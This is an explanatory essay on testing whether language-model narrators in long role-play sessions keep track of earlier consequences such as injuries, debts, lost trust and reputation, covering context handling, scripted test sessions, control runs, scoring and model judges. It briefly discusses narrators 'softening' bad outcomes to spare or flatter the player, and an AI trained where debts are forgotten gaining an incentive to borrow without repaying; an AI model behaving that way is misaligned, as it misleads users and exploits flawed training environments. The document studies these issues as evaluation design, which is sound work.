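# Measuring whether earlier consequences persist in long role-play sessions with language models

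## What it means for a consequence to persist in a role-play session

A role-play session with a language model is a story that a person and a model write together, a few lines at a time. The person, called the player, controls one character and writes what that character says or attempts. The model, called the narrator, describes the world, writes the dialogue for all the other characters and determines what the player's actions lead to. A turn is one message from the player and the narrator's reply, and a long session can run to hundreds of turns.

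*Large Language Models and Games* (Gallotta, Todd and colleagues, 2024) traces the language model's role to the game master of tabletop role-playing games, who creates the plot and characters and adapts both to players who may try anything they can imagine. Its early example of a language model as game master is *AI Dungeon*, a text game that first ran on a version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. The game's maker, Latitude (2026), describes the loop that most such games still share, in which the player enters an action or a message and one model decides what happens.

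A consequence is a lasting change that an earlier event causes in the story. The event might be a character breaking a hand, borrowing forty silver or betraying a friend. The consequence persists if it keeps affecting what happens until something in the story ends it. Human game masters keep track of consequences with memory and notes, while a language model depends on the text that the game's software gives it.

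### What the narrator receives at each turn

A model carries nothing over from one reply to the next, so the software must supply the earlier messages again with each request. OpenAI describes each request for text as "independent and stateless" in its developer guide. OpenAI can store a conversation and attach it automatically, but the model still processes the earlier text as input on each turn.

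The context window limits that input. It is the largest amount of text, including the reply, that a model can handle in one request, and it is measured in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. Leading models now have windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, and Anthropic's *Context windows* lists one million for the current Claude models. Three hundred turns of three hundred tokens each come to only 90,000, so such a model could receive all of a long session word for word.

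Many players get much less than this. Longer input costs more, so games limit it. Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon* lists up to 2,000 tokens for free accounts and up to 4,000 for the next tier. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the text grows, even when there is plenty of space left. Developers therefore have reasons to shorten a session before it fills the window, and they do it in a few standard ways.

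The crudest way to shorten a long session is to drop the oldest text first. Compaction is a more careful method that replaces the earlier part of the session with a shorter summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that the application can compact again when the conversation grows long again, so a later summary may be based on an earlier one. The same page advises developers to write their own summarising instructions when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. OpenAI's compacted history is opaque and not meant for people to read, so a tester can't inspect it to see whether a consequence such as a debt survived.

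The third way is retrieval. The software stores short notes about past events and puts only those that seem relevant to the present moment back into the context, as retrieved memories. According to Latitude's *All About the Memory System*, a model in *AI Dungeon* summarises every six player actions, with the replies to them, as one memory. The system turns each memory into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares these vectors with the vector of the player's latest action and adds the closest matches to the context. For example, when a player returns to the town of Castlebrook, the system retrieves memories about Castlebrook. When the store is full, the system deletes the memories it has used least. Latitude's *Memberships & Benefits* lists a limit of 25 memories for free accounts, enough for about 150 actions.

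Retrieval of this kind probably suits some consequences better than others. A debt to a moneylender is easy to retrieve when the moneylender walks in, but much harder when the player is spending freely two towns away. A broken hand is also hard to retrieve when the player writes "I climb the wall", because the sentence mentions neither the hand nor the fight that broke it.

Latitude's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?* describes how the context window is divided among these pieces. Up to 70 per cent goes to standing material: instructions, essential plot facts, an author's note, the running summary and the latest action. About half of the remainder holds recent story text, a quarter holds retrieved memories and a quarter holds "story cards", which are background notes that appear when their trigger words do. If standing material filled its 70 per cent of a 4,000-token window, the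 narrator would receive about 600 tokens of recent story, perhaps 450 words, and 300 tokens of memories. If the standing material exceeds its share, the software cuts off the end of the summary or omits it, because the summary has the lowest priority.

Some designers prefer to keep the facts outside the prose. Conventional video games have always done so, and the essay *Memory and Knowledge for Characters* (2019) points out that recording an event is easy because a programmer can just set a flag. Huang, Li and Fang (2026) object in *Orchestrated Reality* that in most games with a language model, the narrator only asserts the state of the world in free prose, and "memory" is whatever remains in the context window. Their system keeps the state in structured files, checks each proposed change against rules and inserts the relevant entries into the prompt on every turn. It does not check the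 narration, which could still describe a character using a hand that the files record as broken.

### Four types of consequence

Tabletop games had rules for which consequences last and how severe they are long before language models existed. Fate SRD's *Resolving Attacks*, part of the published rules of *Fate Core*, defines a consequence as an injury or setback that remains a problem after the conflict is over. It grades consequences as mild (a bruised hand), moderate (a deep cut) or severe (a compound fracture), and it counts damage to a reputation or a relationship as well as damage to the body.

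An injury limits what a character can physically do. If a character breaks their right hand, climbing, swordplay and writing should fail, or succeed only slowly and painfully, and people they meet may notice the splint. The limits should match the severity of the injury, so it is as much an error for a bruised hand to prevent all climbing for a month as for a fracture to prevent none.

Debt works differently because it gives someone else a reason to act. The debtor has less to spend, and the creditor can demand payment, refuse further credit or send someone to collect. In a draft rule from the forum post *currently working on the Factions chapter* (2015), a character may ask a faction to absorb some trouble and owes it a favour in return. If the faction later makes a demand, meeting it clears one debt and refusing it adds another. Too many debts bring embargoes, arrest or assassination. Few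 players seek out their creditors, so a debt may come up only if the narrator raises it, whereas an injured hand often comes up because the player tries to use it.

Lost trust is specific to one relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as involving an acceptance of vulnerability, in which a person depends on someone else and leaves them some discretion. Beyond a certain point, more monitoring means less trust. So after a betrayal, the friend may still be polite and may even come along on the journey, but should check the character's claims, withhold secrets, ask for payment in advance or refuse to hold the other end of the rope.

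A character's reputation reaches people who were not there, but only if the news could have traveled, for example through a witness or a body. Guards watch the character more closely, merchants raise their prices, and a stranger may refuse a room or offer a criminal job. Roll20's *Heat*, a rules page for the crime game *Blades in the Dark*, tracks this with points. A gang gains "heat" for each crime according to how visible it was, plus two points if anyone died. Nine points raise the gang's wanted level by one, and a higher level brings a stronger force to arrest them.

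### Accumulation

Consequences accumulate when several are in force at once and some make others worse. A scribe with a broken hand cannot work and so cannot repay a debt. The lender complains around the market, and soon nobody else will lend to the scribe. A narrator could mention each of these troubles in its own scene and still miss the accumulation if someone readily grants the scribe's next request for a loan.

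Game rules can make consequences accumulate in more than one way. *Blades in the Dark* adds up points of "heat". A loud job that leaves someone dead brings six points, and a more contained job with another death brings four. Neither reaches the threshold of nine alone, but together they raise the wanted level and leave one point over. The Fate rules limit the number of slots for consequences, so a character whose mild slot is taken must absorb the next small harm as a moderate or severe consequence. *Prompting Destiny* (2026), a game with a GPT-4 narrator, builds accumulation into its plot, which runs through four seasons. A decision about a famine in autumn affects what happens in winter.

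Some consequences are unrelated. A character's broken hand should not make an innkeeper suspicious, for example, and a narrator that lets every misfortune worsen every other is also making an error.

### Legitimate endings

A consequence persists if it lasts as long as events in the story justify. It can fade without this being a mistake, as when a bone heals, a debtor pays, a friend forgives, or a newer scandal replaces an old one.

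The Fate SRD rules set two conditions for recovery. Someone must first succeed at a suitable treatment, such as first aid for a cut, or counselling or a night out with friends for a mental injury. Then time must pass in the game: one scene for a mild consequence, a whole session for a moderate one, and a whole scenario for a severe one. In the meantime the consequence changes form, so that "Broken Leg" may become "Stuck in a Cast". The narration should therefore pass through intermediate states, and it is not an error for a character to still be in a cast when the rules allow it. A healing potion may shorten the process, but the injury should still last for at least one scene in which it could matter. The most serious class of harm, beyond severe, changes a character permanently.

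Other types of consequence end in other ways. A debt ends when it is repaid or the creditor cancels it. Forgiveness takes more than an apology; the betrayed friend needs some reason to risk trusting again, such as a promise that was hard to keep. In *Blades in the Dark*, the wanted level falls only when someone goes to prison for the gang's crimes, though this can be an enemy the gang has framed. When time alone is enough to end a consequence, it is story time that counts, because forty turns may cover a single night and one turn may cover a winter.

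Persistence is hard to judge because the narrator controls the world and can end a consequence at any time. If a wandering healer appears one turn after a fracture and mends it, the injury ends within the story, but the player has given up nothing and has not had to wait. Whether that ending is legitimate depends on what the story had already established about healers, so a test script should specify the permitted endings in advance.

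### Five explanations for one sentence

Suppose a player's character, Mara, breaks her right hand on turn 12. By turn 90, six days have passed in the story and nobody has treated the hand. The player writes that Mara climbs a rope to a tower window, and the narrator replies, "You climb hand over hand and slip in through the window." The narrator could have written the same sentence for a woman with two good hands. At least five different histories could have produced this reply.

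1. The injury left the context. Turn 12 was too old to fit, no summary covered it, and the software retrieved no memory of the fight.
2. The summary dropped or weakened the injury. It reads "Mara fought a guard and escaped", or it has turned the fracture into a sore hand.
3. The injury is in the context but the model cannot recall it. The words "broken right hand" are there in full, and yet the model, when someone asks it outside the fiction whether Mara is hurt, answers that she is well.
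4. The model can recall the injury but the narration does not use it. To the same question the model answers correctly that the hand is broken and has not healed. It would have been just as likely to ignore good fortune, say a charm from turn 12 that strengthened Mara's grip.
5. The narration uses the injury less because it is bad for the player. The model again answers correctly, but this time it would have remembered the charm on the rope, and only the fracture goes missing.

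The first three are forms of forgetting, in which the consequence is missing from the text the model receives or the model cannot report it when asked. The last two are failures of use, in which the model can report the consequence but the narration continues as if it had not happened. Softening is the part of this failure of use that affects bad consequences more than matched good ones. The term refers to a pattern in what the narrator writes, not an intent.

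One session can contain several of these problems. A summary may reduce "broken" to "sore", and the narrator may then treat even the soreness lightly. A larger window might fix the first problem and a better summary the second, but neither would do much about softening.

### Why the difference matters

According to Latitude, the promise of *AI Dungeon* is that choices matter, and choices the model forgets become meaningless. When the company opened Voyage, its second role-play platform, in August 2026, its chief executive said that players had kept asking for an experience that could challenge them and for characters that remembered what they did. Better memory could satisfy the second request but not the first if the narrator remembers every injury but never makes the game harder because of one.

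When a training simulation loses track of a consequence, the learner learns the wrong lesson. A manager who breaks a promise in the first hour of a practice negotiation and meets no distrust in the third has practised in a setting where broken promises do no harm. The same problem applies when the learner is an AI system. Latitude suggests that Voyage's engine could provide environments for AI research with long-term objectives and many interacting characters. If debts are forgotten in such an environment, an AI system trained there has an incentive to borrow without repaying.

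People also read long role-plays as evidence of a model's character, such as whether it flatters people or is willing to disappoint them. For that purpose, the five histories behind Mara's climb differ greatly. If turn 12 never reached the model, the easy ascent is no evidence of whether the model is lenient. If the model could report the fracture and would have used the charm, the same ascent is some evidence that it spares the player. A reader with only the transcript cannot tell which of the two happened.

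## How a long test session is scripted

Scripting a session removes some of the uncertainty about why the model gave a reply such as Mara's easy climb. The tester decides in advance what will happen to the player's character, on which later turns it should matter, and what could legitimately end its effect, then runs the session many times.

Take a session of 160 turns in which the player controls Edda, a courier staying in a walled village with her companion Tobin. Four planted events happen early:

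- Turn 6: a cart slips off its block and a wheel crushes Edda's left hand.
- Turn 11: she borrows forty silver from Maren, a moneylender, and promises to repay it on the fifth morning.
- Turn 17: she swears to Tobin that she never opened his letter, and he shows her the broken seal.
- Turn 24: raiders attack the gate, and she throws down her spear and runs while the whole village watches.

The tester introduces each event in the player's line, for example "The wheel comes down on my left hand and I hear the bones break." The narrator may still reply that the wheel only grazed her, so the tester checks each reply before going on. Discarding every run in which the narrator plays down the injury would make a lenient narrator look stricter than it is, so the results should include a count of those runs. The tester can instead write the narrator's reply on those four turns, which guarantees the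 event but puts a few lines the narrator didn't write into its history.

### The ledger

The tester keeps one ledger entry for each consequence.

| Consequence | Cause | Severity | What it rules out | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crushed left hand | Cart wheel, turn 6 | Severe | Gripping or pulling with the left hand; quick, painless success at any two-handed task | Several weeks of story time (no healer in the village can mend bone) |
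| Debt of forty silver | Loan from Maren, turn 11 | Moderate; severe from the fifth morning | New credit from Maren; a friendly meeting in which she never brings up the money | Repayment in full, or a service that Maren accepts as worth forty silver |
| Tobin's lost trust | Lie about the letter, turn 17 | Moderate | Tobin taking Edda's word, or lending her anything valuable without conditions | An honest act that costs Edda something and that Tobin learns about |
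| Reputation for cowardice | Flight from the gate, turn 24 | Moderate | Villagers following her into danger without objection | A brave act in front of witnesses |

*Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues, 2026) represents this kind of record as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, a set of facts it adds (Add) and a set it deletes (Del). If *w* is the set of facts that are true now, an action is possible only when all its preconditions are in *w*. It leads to the new state (*w* \ Del) ∪ Add, which is the old facts minus the deleted ones, plus the added ones. The accident at turn 6 deletes the fact "Edda's left hand works". Climbing a rope has that fact as a precondition, so the climb stays impossible until something in the story adds the fact again. The loan adds "Edda owes Maren forty silver", and repayment deletes it.

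This notation doesn't express severity well, because a fact in it is either true or false. *RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses numbers instead. Its games track quantities such as a trust level, and an event can start only when the numbers meet its condition. A tester could let Tobin lend his horse only if his trust is six or more, though someone still has to decide how many points a lie removes.

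The ledger has to be hidden from the narrator. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes what a character can recall from what the running game has recorded, and the test would be much easier if the narrator could read that record.

The tester updates the ledger after every reply. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, give each fact a permanent identifier and mark an outdated fact as negated instead of deleting it, so that anyone can trace when it stopped being true. They also check each reply for conflicts with the ledger before accepting new facts from it. Without that check, if the narrator has Edda swing up a rope with both hands, the updater would record her injured hand as healed, and the rest of the session would no longer test the injury. Ma and colleagues end a session at the first confirmed conflict. A test of persistence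 has to continue, because a narrator that ignores the injury on turn 38 may still take it into account on turn 158.

### Opportunity turns

Each consequence gets one opportunity turn near turn 40 and another near turn 80.

| Consequence | Near turn 40 | Near turn 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Crushed hand | 38: Edda climbs a rope to the mill loft | 78: she rows across the river |
| Debt | 40: she stops at Maren's stall in the market | 80: she joins Maren's table at the inn |
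| Lost trust | 42: she asks to borrow Tobin's horse | 82: she asks Tobin to vouch for her to a ferryman |
| Reputation | 44: she offers herself as militia captain | 84: she asks for volunteers for a night patrol |

Half of the runs swap the two sets of scenes. Otherwise, a lower result near turn 80 might only mean that narrators overlook the earlier consequence more often in rowing scenes than in climbing scenes.

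On turn 158 all four consequences apply at once. Edda wants to lead a party over the wall to take back grain from the raiders, and the player writes, "I ask Maren to pay for the lanterns and Tobin to hold my rope, tell the others to follow me, and start down the wall." Maren should bring up her overdue money, Tobin should hesitate or want assurance, the villagers should object to their leader, and Edda should be unable to hold the rope properly. The stakes are deliberately moderate, because if a child were drowning, decent people would put their grudges aside and leaving out the debt would be correct.

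### Filler turns and the story clock

The four planted turns, nine opportunity turns and eight bedtimes leave 139 filler turns, in which Edda delivers parcels, looks for a missing church bell and hears gossip about a wedding. Filler creates the gap over which a consequence has to last. *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026), a test of memory in long conversations, makes the amount of filler adjustable. Its standard version uses four turns of conversation for each batch of facts, and a harder version uses ten. The harder version also has more batches and needs a context window of over 512,000 tokens.

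Filler lines have to avoid two-handed work, borrowing, leadership and brave deeds. They also keep Tobin busy in the stables, because any long talk with a companion Edda has lied to is an opportunity turn, even if the tester didn't plan it. The narrator may still mention the bandaged hand or send someone to collect for Maren. This is a good sign, but it also puts the consequence back into the recent text and makes the next opportunity turn easier, so the tester logs each time it happens.

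The script also controls how much story time passes. Edda goes to bed on turns 15, 30, 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and the narrator's instructions say that a night passes only when she sleeps. Turn 158 therefore falls on the ninth day, far too early for the bones to have healed, and Maren's loan falls due between the two sets of scenes. Without this rule, the narrator could write "a month later", and the hand could legitimately have healed by then. *E2SIM* (2026), a simulation of everyday human behaviour, also advances in set time slots and carries the consequences of each action forward in a shared world state.

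### What the player's lines leave out

On turn 38 the player writes, "I take hold of the rope and start up to the loft." The line doesn't mention the character's earlier hand injury, because "I climb carefully, favouring my bad hand" would give the narrator the information being tested. It also leaves the outcome to the narrator, since "I climb up and step into the loft" would already decide that the climb succeeds.

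*Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for writing such lines. In one example, a user mentions preparing for an important exam and wanting no distractions, and much later asks whether to start a new television series. A model drafts the early remark and the later question, and software discards pairs that share too many words or are too close in meaning. People then confirm that a good answer depends on the early remark. The best of the eleven language models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 72 per cent on ordinary questions about stated facts and 26 per cent on these indirect ones. Models newer than this one, which dates from 2025, may do better, but the gap suggests that a careless player line could raise a model's score substantially by hinting at the earlier event.

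The rule makes the test somewhat harder than ordinary play, because many real players would mention the hand themselves.

### Fixed lines or a simulated player

The simplest script fixes all 160 player lines, so every narrator receives the same lines and another tester can reuse them exactly. But *One Battle After Another* (2025) points out that scripted conversations in general don't account for how the model's own replies change what follows. For example, Edda asks for Tobin's horse on turn 42 even if the narrator killed it on turn 33.

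Fixed lines can also make a test easier. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured whether assistants keep track of a user's changing requirements. On 200 matched cases, the models passed 43.5 per cent when fixed templates supplied the user's information and 36.5 per cent when a simulated user reacted to their replies. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the templates stating the facts more plainly. They also found that user lines from one model's session do not transfer safely to another's. They paired models where one had passed a case and the other had failed it, and gave one model the user lines from the other's conversation. Its result flipped to match the other's in 46 to 54 per cent of cases, compared with 3.6 per cent when a model replayed lines from its own earlier run. Edda's lines should therefore come from a script the tester wrote before any narrator played it,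 rather than from a transcript of one narrator's best session.

Giving a model narrator replies it didn't write also affects how it continues the session, though the measured effect is modest. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) took five real role-play conversations and rewrote the character's replies to be better or worse, keeping the players' turns and the plot the same. When four models continued these conversations, the better histories raised their scores by about 0.21 on a five-point scale and the worse ones lowered them by about 0.13. The study rewrote the character's whole side of the conversation, so four written replies at the planted turns should have a smaller effect.

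A simulated player is a second language model that writes Edda's lines. It can adapt to events such as the horse's death, but its own habits can affect the test. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulated users and finds the simulated ones too cooperative and too alike, which raised the tested agents' success rates above those with real people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing only the model that played the user changed success rates by nearly nine points. Zhu and colleagues add that a model prompted to play the user in a role-play tends to write polished narrative prose, which steers the other model. A cooperative Edda might apologise to Tobin on turn 20 and repay Maren on turn 50, legitimately resolving two consequences before the test could check whether they persisted. A literary Edda would keep describing her ruined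 hand, reminding the tested model of the injury.

Designs that mix fixed scripting with model-written dialogue reduce these problems. In Chen and colleagues' simulator, one model interprets the latest reply, fixed rules choose the user's next move, and a model then words that move. Changing the simulator's underlying model changed pass rates by at most four points. Cheng and colleagues use fixed lines to introduce the important facts and let a simulated user improvise the rest. Their human annotators found the improvised dialogue consistent with the planned facts in 99.2 per cent of 748 items.

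For Edda, a sensible split is to script the 21 lines for planted events, opportunities and bedtimes in advance, and let a simulated player write the filler under the restrictions above. Each opportunity line also needs a substitute, so that if the horse is dead, for example, Edda asks for Tobin's sword instead.

### Control runs

A control run leaves out the planted event to check whether later outcomes depend on it. Tobin might refuse to lend his horse to anybody, and a village might well prefer a local captain to a courier who arrived this week, so either outcome could happen without the event and still look like its consequence. In the control run, the wheel crushes an empty crate on turn 6, in a line of the same length, and the rest of the script stays the same.

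*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) pairs such runs by copying a conversation up to a chosen point, changing one user message in the copy, and comparing how the two versions continue. A tester could likewise play Edda's session once to turn 5, then let the accident happen in only one of two copies.

Using histories of equal length guards against the objection that a shorter history is easier to handle. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They replaced the model's earlier replies in recorded conversations with "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to the original length, and then replayed the user's side. Scores rose by 0.069 with the short version and 0.068 with the long one, so shortening did not explain the change. However, their tasks were things like coding and arithmetic, so a role-play tester should still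 match the lengths.

It is best to remove one event at a time, which requires four controls. Tobin saw Edda run from the gate, so he might refuse her the horse even if she had never lied to him. A control with no planted events could not separate these two reasons. If, to use invented numbers, he refuses in 16 of 20 full sessions and in 9 of 20 sessions without the lie, the lie accounts for 7 refusals in 20, or 35 percentage points. A mirrored event can also replace the original, for example one in which Maren owes Edda forty silver.

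### Repeated runs and the unit of analysis

The narrator's replies can vary between runs even when the player's lines are scripted. Ma and colleagues note that hosted models can produce different text under identical settings. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that, across 60,000 runs of AI agents, single-run scores for the same system varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness from word choice.

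The number of runs needed depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which detecting a two-point gain took about 9 runs of a 500-task test and detecting a one-point gain took about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Edda's session is a single task, so it needs many more runs to detect differences that small.

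Clerc and colleagues played 100 simulated sessions of an interactive *Little Red Riding Hood* for each system they compared. They stopped when one more session changed the running averages by less than 0.005. This rule is weak because after 200 sessions no further score between 0 and 1 could move an average by that much, however erratic the scores were. Some of their measures had a standard deviation of 0.41, which gives a standard error of about 0.04 after 100 sessions.

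Edda's script yields twelve checks per session: four near turn 40, four near turn 80 and four on turn 158. Twenty sessions give 240 checks, but the checks within a session are not independent. If the narrator lets Edda climb with both hands on turn 38, that sentence is still in its context on turn 78 and suggests that the hand is fine. Clerc and colleagues observed that a session "tends to succeed or fail as a whole".

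The design effect, a formula from survey sampling that *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, estimates the size of this problem. It is 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of checks in a session and ρ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly they resemble one another. With *n* = 12 and an invented ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 6.5, so the 240 checks give about as much information as 37 independent ones.

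In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) pooled all the turns from 202 conversations and found 81 statistical associations that looked significant. After correction for the dependence between turns, 34 of them (42 per cent) disappeared. Running totals were affected most, with 11,639 pairs of turns carrying about as much information as 435 independent observations. Turns will be dependent in other conversations too, but the 42 per cent may not hold elsewhere because the data came from only five users.

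Schessl's remedy is to resample whole conversations. For Edda, the tester would draw twenty sessions at random from the original twenty, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. Doing this a couple of thousand times would show how much the result varies. The result would still apply to only one story, so a claim about how a narrator treats injuries or debts in general needs several scripts, with the script as the unit of analysis.

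### The accumulation score

The accumulation score is the number of consequences honoured divided by the number in force:

A(*t*) = H(*t*) / F(*t*)

Here F(*t*) counts the consequences in force at checkpoint *t*, and H(*t*) counts those that the narration honours there. The checkpoints are the two sets of scenes near turns 40 and 80 and the scene on turn 158, because these are the only points where the narration has an opportunity to honour every consequence in force. Each consequence counts as 1 or 0 in this simple version, although a grading scale can give partial credit.

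Dividing by all turns instead would hide most failures. Yu and colleagues score the share of rounds without errors, which suits games where rules govern events throughout. But in Edda's session, a narrator that failed on all nine opportunity turns and made no other mistakes would still score 151 out of 160, or 94 per cent.

The following numbers are invented and describe a single run.

| Checkpoint | In force | Honoured | Score |
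|---|---|---|---|
| Turns 38–44 | 4 | Hand, debt, trust | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Turns 78–84 | 4 | Debt, trust | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Turn 158 | 3 | Trust | 1/3 = 0.33 |

Only three consequences are in force at the end because, on turn 112 of this run, Edda happened to find Maren's stolen cashbox and Maren cancelled the loan in return. The ledger entry allows the debt to end this way. Counting the debt anyway would lower the final score to 0.25 by penalising the narrator for dropping a debt that no longer existed.

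To compare narrators, the tester scores each session and then averages across sessions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that twenty sessions average 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45 at the three checkpoints, and that the control runs, in which the planted events never happened, pass the same checks 30 per cent of the time. Subtracting the control rate leaves 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15. By the last checkpoint the raw score has fallen by about 44 per cent, but the part that the planted events explain has fallen by 70 per cent.

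The score on turn 158 may be low because the planted events are far back or because one reply has to deal with four consequences at once. To tell which, some runs should spread the last four opportunities over turns 152 to 158, one at a time. If the score recovers, the problem was having to deal with all four at once. If it stays low, distance is the likelier cause, which can be tested by moving the events nearer or farther.

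Because the score counts each consequence separately, the tester also needs to ask whether the outcome of the last scene is as hard on Edda as the four together should make it. The narrator could have Maren charge double for the lanterns, Tobin tie the rope to a post, two villagers stay at home, and Edda be lowered down the wall in a sling. That would score four out of four, but the raid could still succeed without difficulty.

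## Grading whether later narration honours a consequence

A six-grade scale can record cases that a yes-or-no check can't, such as when the narrator mentions Edda's crushed hand but treats it as a bruise. The table applies the scale to turn 38, where the player writes, "I take hold of the rope and start up to the loft."

| Grade | Sample narration | Why it earns the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | "You swarm up the rope, both fists locked tight, and swing into the loft." | The left hand grips, which the ledger rules out |
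| Ignored though relevant | "Soon you are standing in the loft among the flour sacks." | The climb goes as it would for someone with two good hands |
| Weakened | "Your sore hand complains on the way up, but you make good time." | The injury appears, but as something much milder than crushed bones |
| Honoured | "Your left hand won't close. You get a yard up on one arm and slide back down." | The injury changes the outcome as much as its severity requires |
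| Properly ended | "The splint came off last week. Your grip is stiff but sound, and you climb slowly to the loft." | Enough story time has passed for the bones to heal (true only of a much longer session) |
| Not applicable | "The miller calls you round to the back stairs, and you walk up." | Walking upstairs doesn't need the left hand |

A contradiction is a statement that cannot be true while the ledger entry is in force, such as Edda gripping a rope with both fists. Narration that only says she arrived in the loft also makes the climb far too easy, but it is graded "ignored" because she might have hauled herself up on one arm without the narrator describing it. Both count as failures, and they are worth recording separately because a reader can confirm a contradiction from the sentence alone, while "ignored" depends on how hard the reader thinks the climb should have been.

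A consequence is "properly ended" only if it ended in a way the ledger permits. Only two nights have passed since the session began by turn 38, so the line about the splint would be a contradiction on that turn. The debt can end sooner, and once Maren has cancelled it, a friendly meeting with her is correct.

The back stairs are harder to grade. If the story had already mentioned them, the injury doesn't come up. If the miller looks at Edda's bandage before pointing to them, the narration has honoured the injury. But a narrator might also invent stairs whenever a climb would hurt, and each case would look reasonable on its own. The tester should therefore count "not applicable" grades in the control runs too. Stairs in 8 of 20 injured runs and 1 of 20 uninjured ones would suggest that the narrator is adding them to spare Edda the climb.

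One way to calculate the accumulation score is to average the grades, counting honoured as 1, weakened as 0.5, and contradicted or ignored as 0. The average excludes consequences that have properly ended or do not apply. If the four grades near turn 40 are honoured, weakened, ignored and not applicable, the score is 1.5 out of 3, or 0.5. The half point is arbitrary, so it helps to also report the score with "weakened" counted as 0 and as 1, which here gives 0.33 and 0.67.

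The scale has no grade for narration that exaggerates a consequence, such as saying that Edda's crushed hand leaves her unable to walk. A separate flag can record those cases without adding a seventh grade.

### When silence is correct

On most filler turns, the narrator has no reason to mention Edda's hand. When she hears gossip about a wedding, for example, having two good hands would make no difference. These turns are graded "not applicable", because grading them "ignored" would add false failures that obscure the real results, and grading them "honoured" would credit the narrator for doing nothing.

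Rewarding mentions would also favour a narrator that ended every reply with "your hand still aches" but let Edda climb, row and fight as before. A little evidence suggests that people dislike badly timed reminders in ordinary conversation. In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) studied a diary chatbot that 40 people used for four months. In the eight rated sessions where the chatbot brought up the past at a bad moment, satisfaction averaged about half a standard deviation below the user's norm. This is a small sample, and it comes from a diary rather than a game, but a test that rewarded constant reminders could easily make a narrator worse to play with.

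In the opposite case, the consequence affects what a character does but isn't mentioned. When Edda asks for his horse, Tobin might answer, "I'll ride, and you can sit behind me." He says nothing about the letter or the broken seal, but he keeps control of the horse, as a wary friend would. The grade is "honoured" because he hasn't lent her anything valuable without conditions, which the ledger rules out.

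*We Are What We Remember* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar rule in the instructions for MemReal-Bench, its test of long character conversations. A reply can show use of a memory through words, actions or reactions, without recounting the past. If a user once asked a character to keep some distance, a reply in which the character does so can count without repeating the request. But generic politeness and silence don't count. The effect must have a concrete basis in the reply, and it must be something that nobody could infer from the user's latest line alone.

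A single passage can still mislead, since Tobin might keep the reins because he is fond of the horse and not because of the lie. The grader only decides whether the passage fits the ledger entry, and the control runs show whether the lie made the difference.

### What the judge receives

Twenty full sessions and twenty of each of the four control versions yield 1,200 passages to grade. People can grade them but are slow, so most studies use a judge, a language model that grades another model's text.

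Grading is much easier if the judge doesn't have to find the original event. For each passage, it can receive the ledger entry, the player's line, the narrator's reply and perhaps the two turns before them. This comes to a few hundred words whether the event happened 30 turns ago or 150, but the method works only if the ledger is up to date.

In NCP-Bench, a test Ma and colleagues built from the plots of 100 films, the judge receives the facts in force, the player's latest line, the narrator's reply and all earlier replies. For every conflict, it must cite the violated fact's identifier and give a short reason. The judge's instructions allow a reply to change a listed fact as long as the reply itself describes the change. A persistence test should be stricter and accept that a consequence has ended only when the ledger records its end.

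Verdicts are easier to check when the grader must quote its evidence. Jia and colleagues ask for the exact words in the reply that show the memory in use, or an empty field if there are none. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, require two quotations, one from the later passage and one from the passage it contradicts. Software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the text and reject the verdict if they don't. The quotations may still not support the verdict, but a person can check that in seconds.

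A grade of "ignored" is hard to support with a quotation because the narration never mentions the consequence. The judge can instead quote the passage where the consequence should have made a difference, such as "Soon you are standing in the loft."

Jia and colleagues hide from the judge which system wrote each reply. A tester should also hide the turn number and whether the passage comes from a control run, since a judge told that a turn is late may grade it lower. It is also safer to use a judge from a different developer than the narrator's. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) lists preferences for a model's own output and for longer answers among the known biases of judges.

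The same paper reports that several studies have found judges crowding their scores towards the middle of a scale. Its own subject is clinical scoring, but the habit could cause trouble here, because "weakened" is the natural refuge for a judge that is unsure. One remedy is to ask yes-or-no questions and let fixed rules work out the grade:

- Does the passage describe the left hand as sound, or show it gripping or pulling?
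- Does the injury make any difference to what happens?
- Is that difference as large as the ledger's severity requires?

If the answer to the opening question is yes, the grade is "contradicted". Otherwise, the grade is "ignored" if there is no difference, "weakened" if the difference is too small, and "honoured" if it is adequate. Ma and colleagues cite CheckEval, a 2025 method that splits complex judgements into checklists like this one to make judges more reliable.

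### Confirming a reported failure

Even a small rate of false alarms adds up over a long session. If a judge wrongly flagged one sound reply in a hundred, a flawless narrator would have a 63 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in 100 turns (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). NCP-Bench ends a run at the first confirmed conflict, so unchecked errors at this rate would cut short most flawless runs of that length. If a second check dismissed nine of every ten false flags, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent.

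Ma and colleagues therefore send every reported conflict to a second judge, which requires stronger evidence to confirm it. This judge sees the original report but has to decide again from the text. It rejects reports based only on a missing transitional detail, or on a character planning something forbidden without doing it. Their instructions describe this step as a correction rather than a more lenient reading, so a conflict with clear support in the text should still be confirmed.

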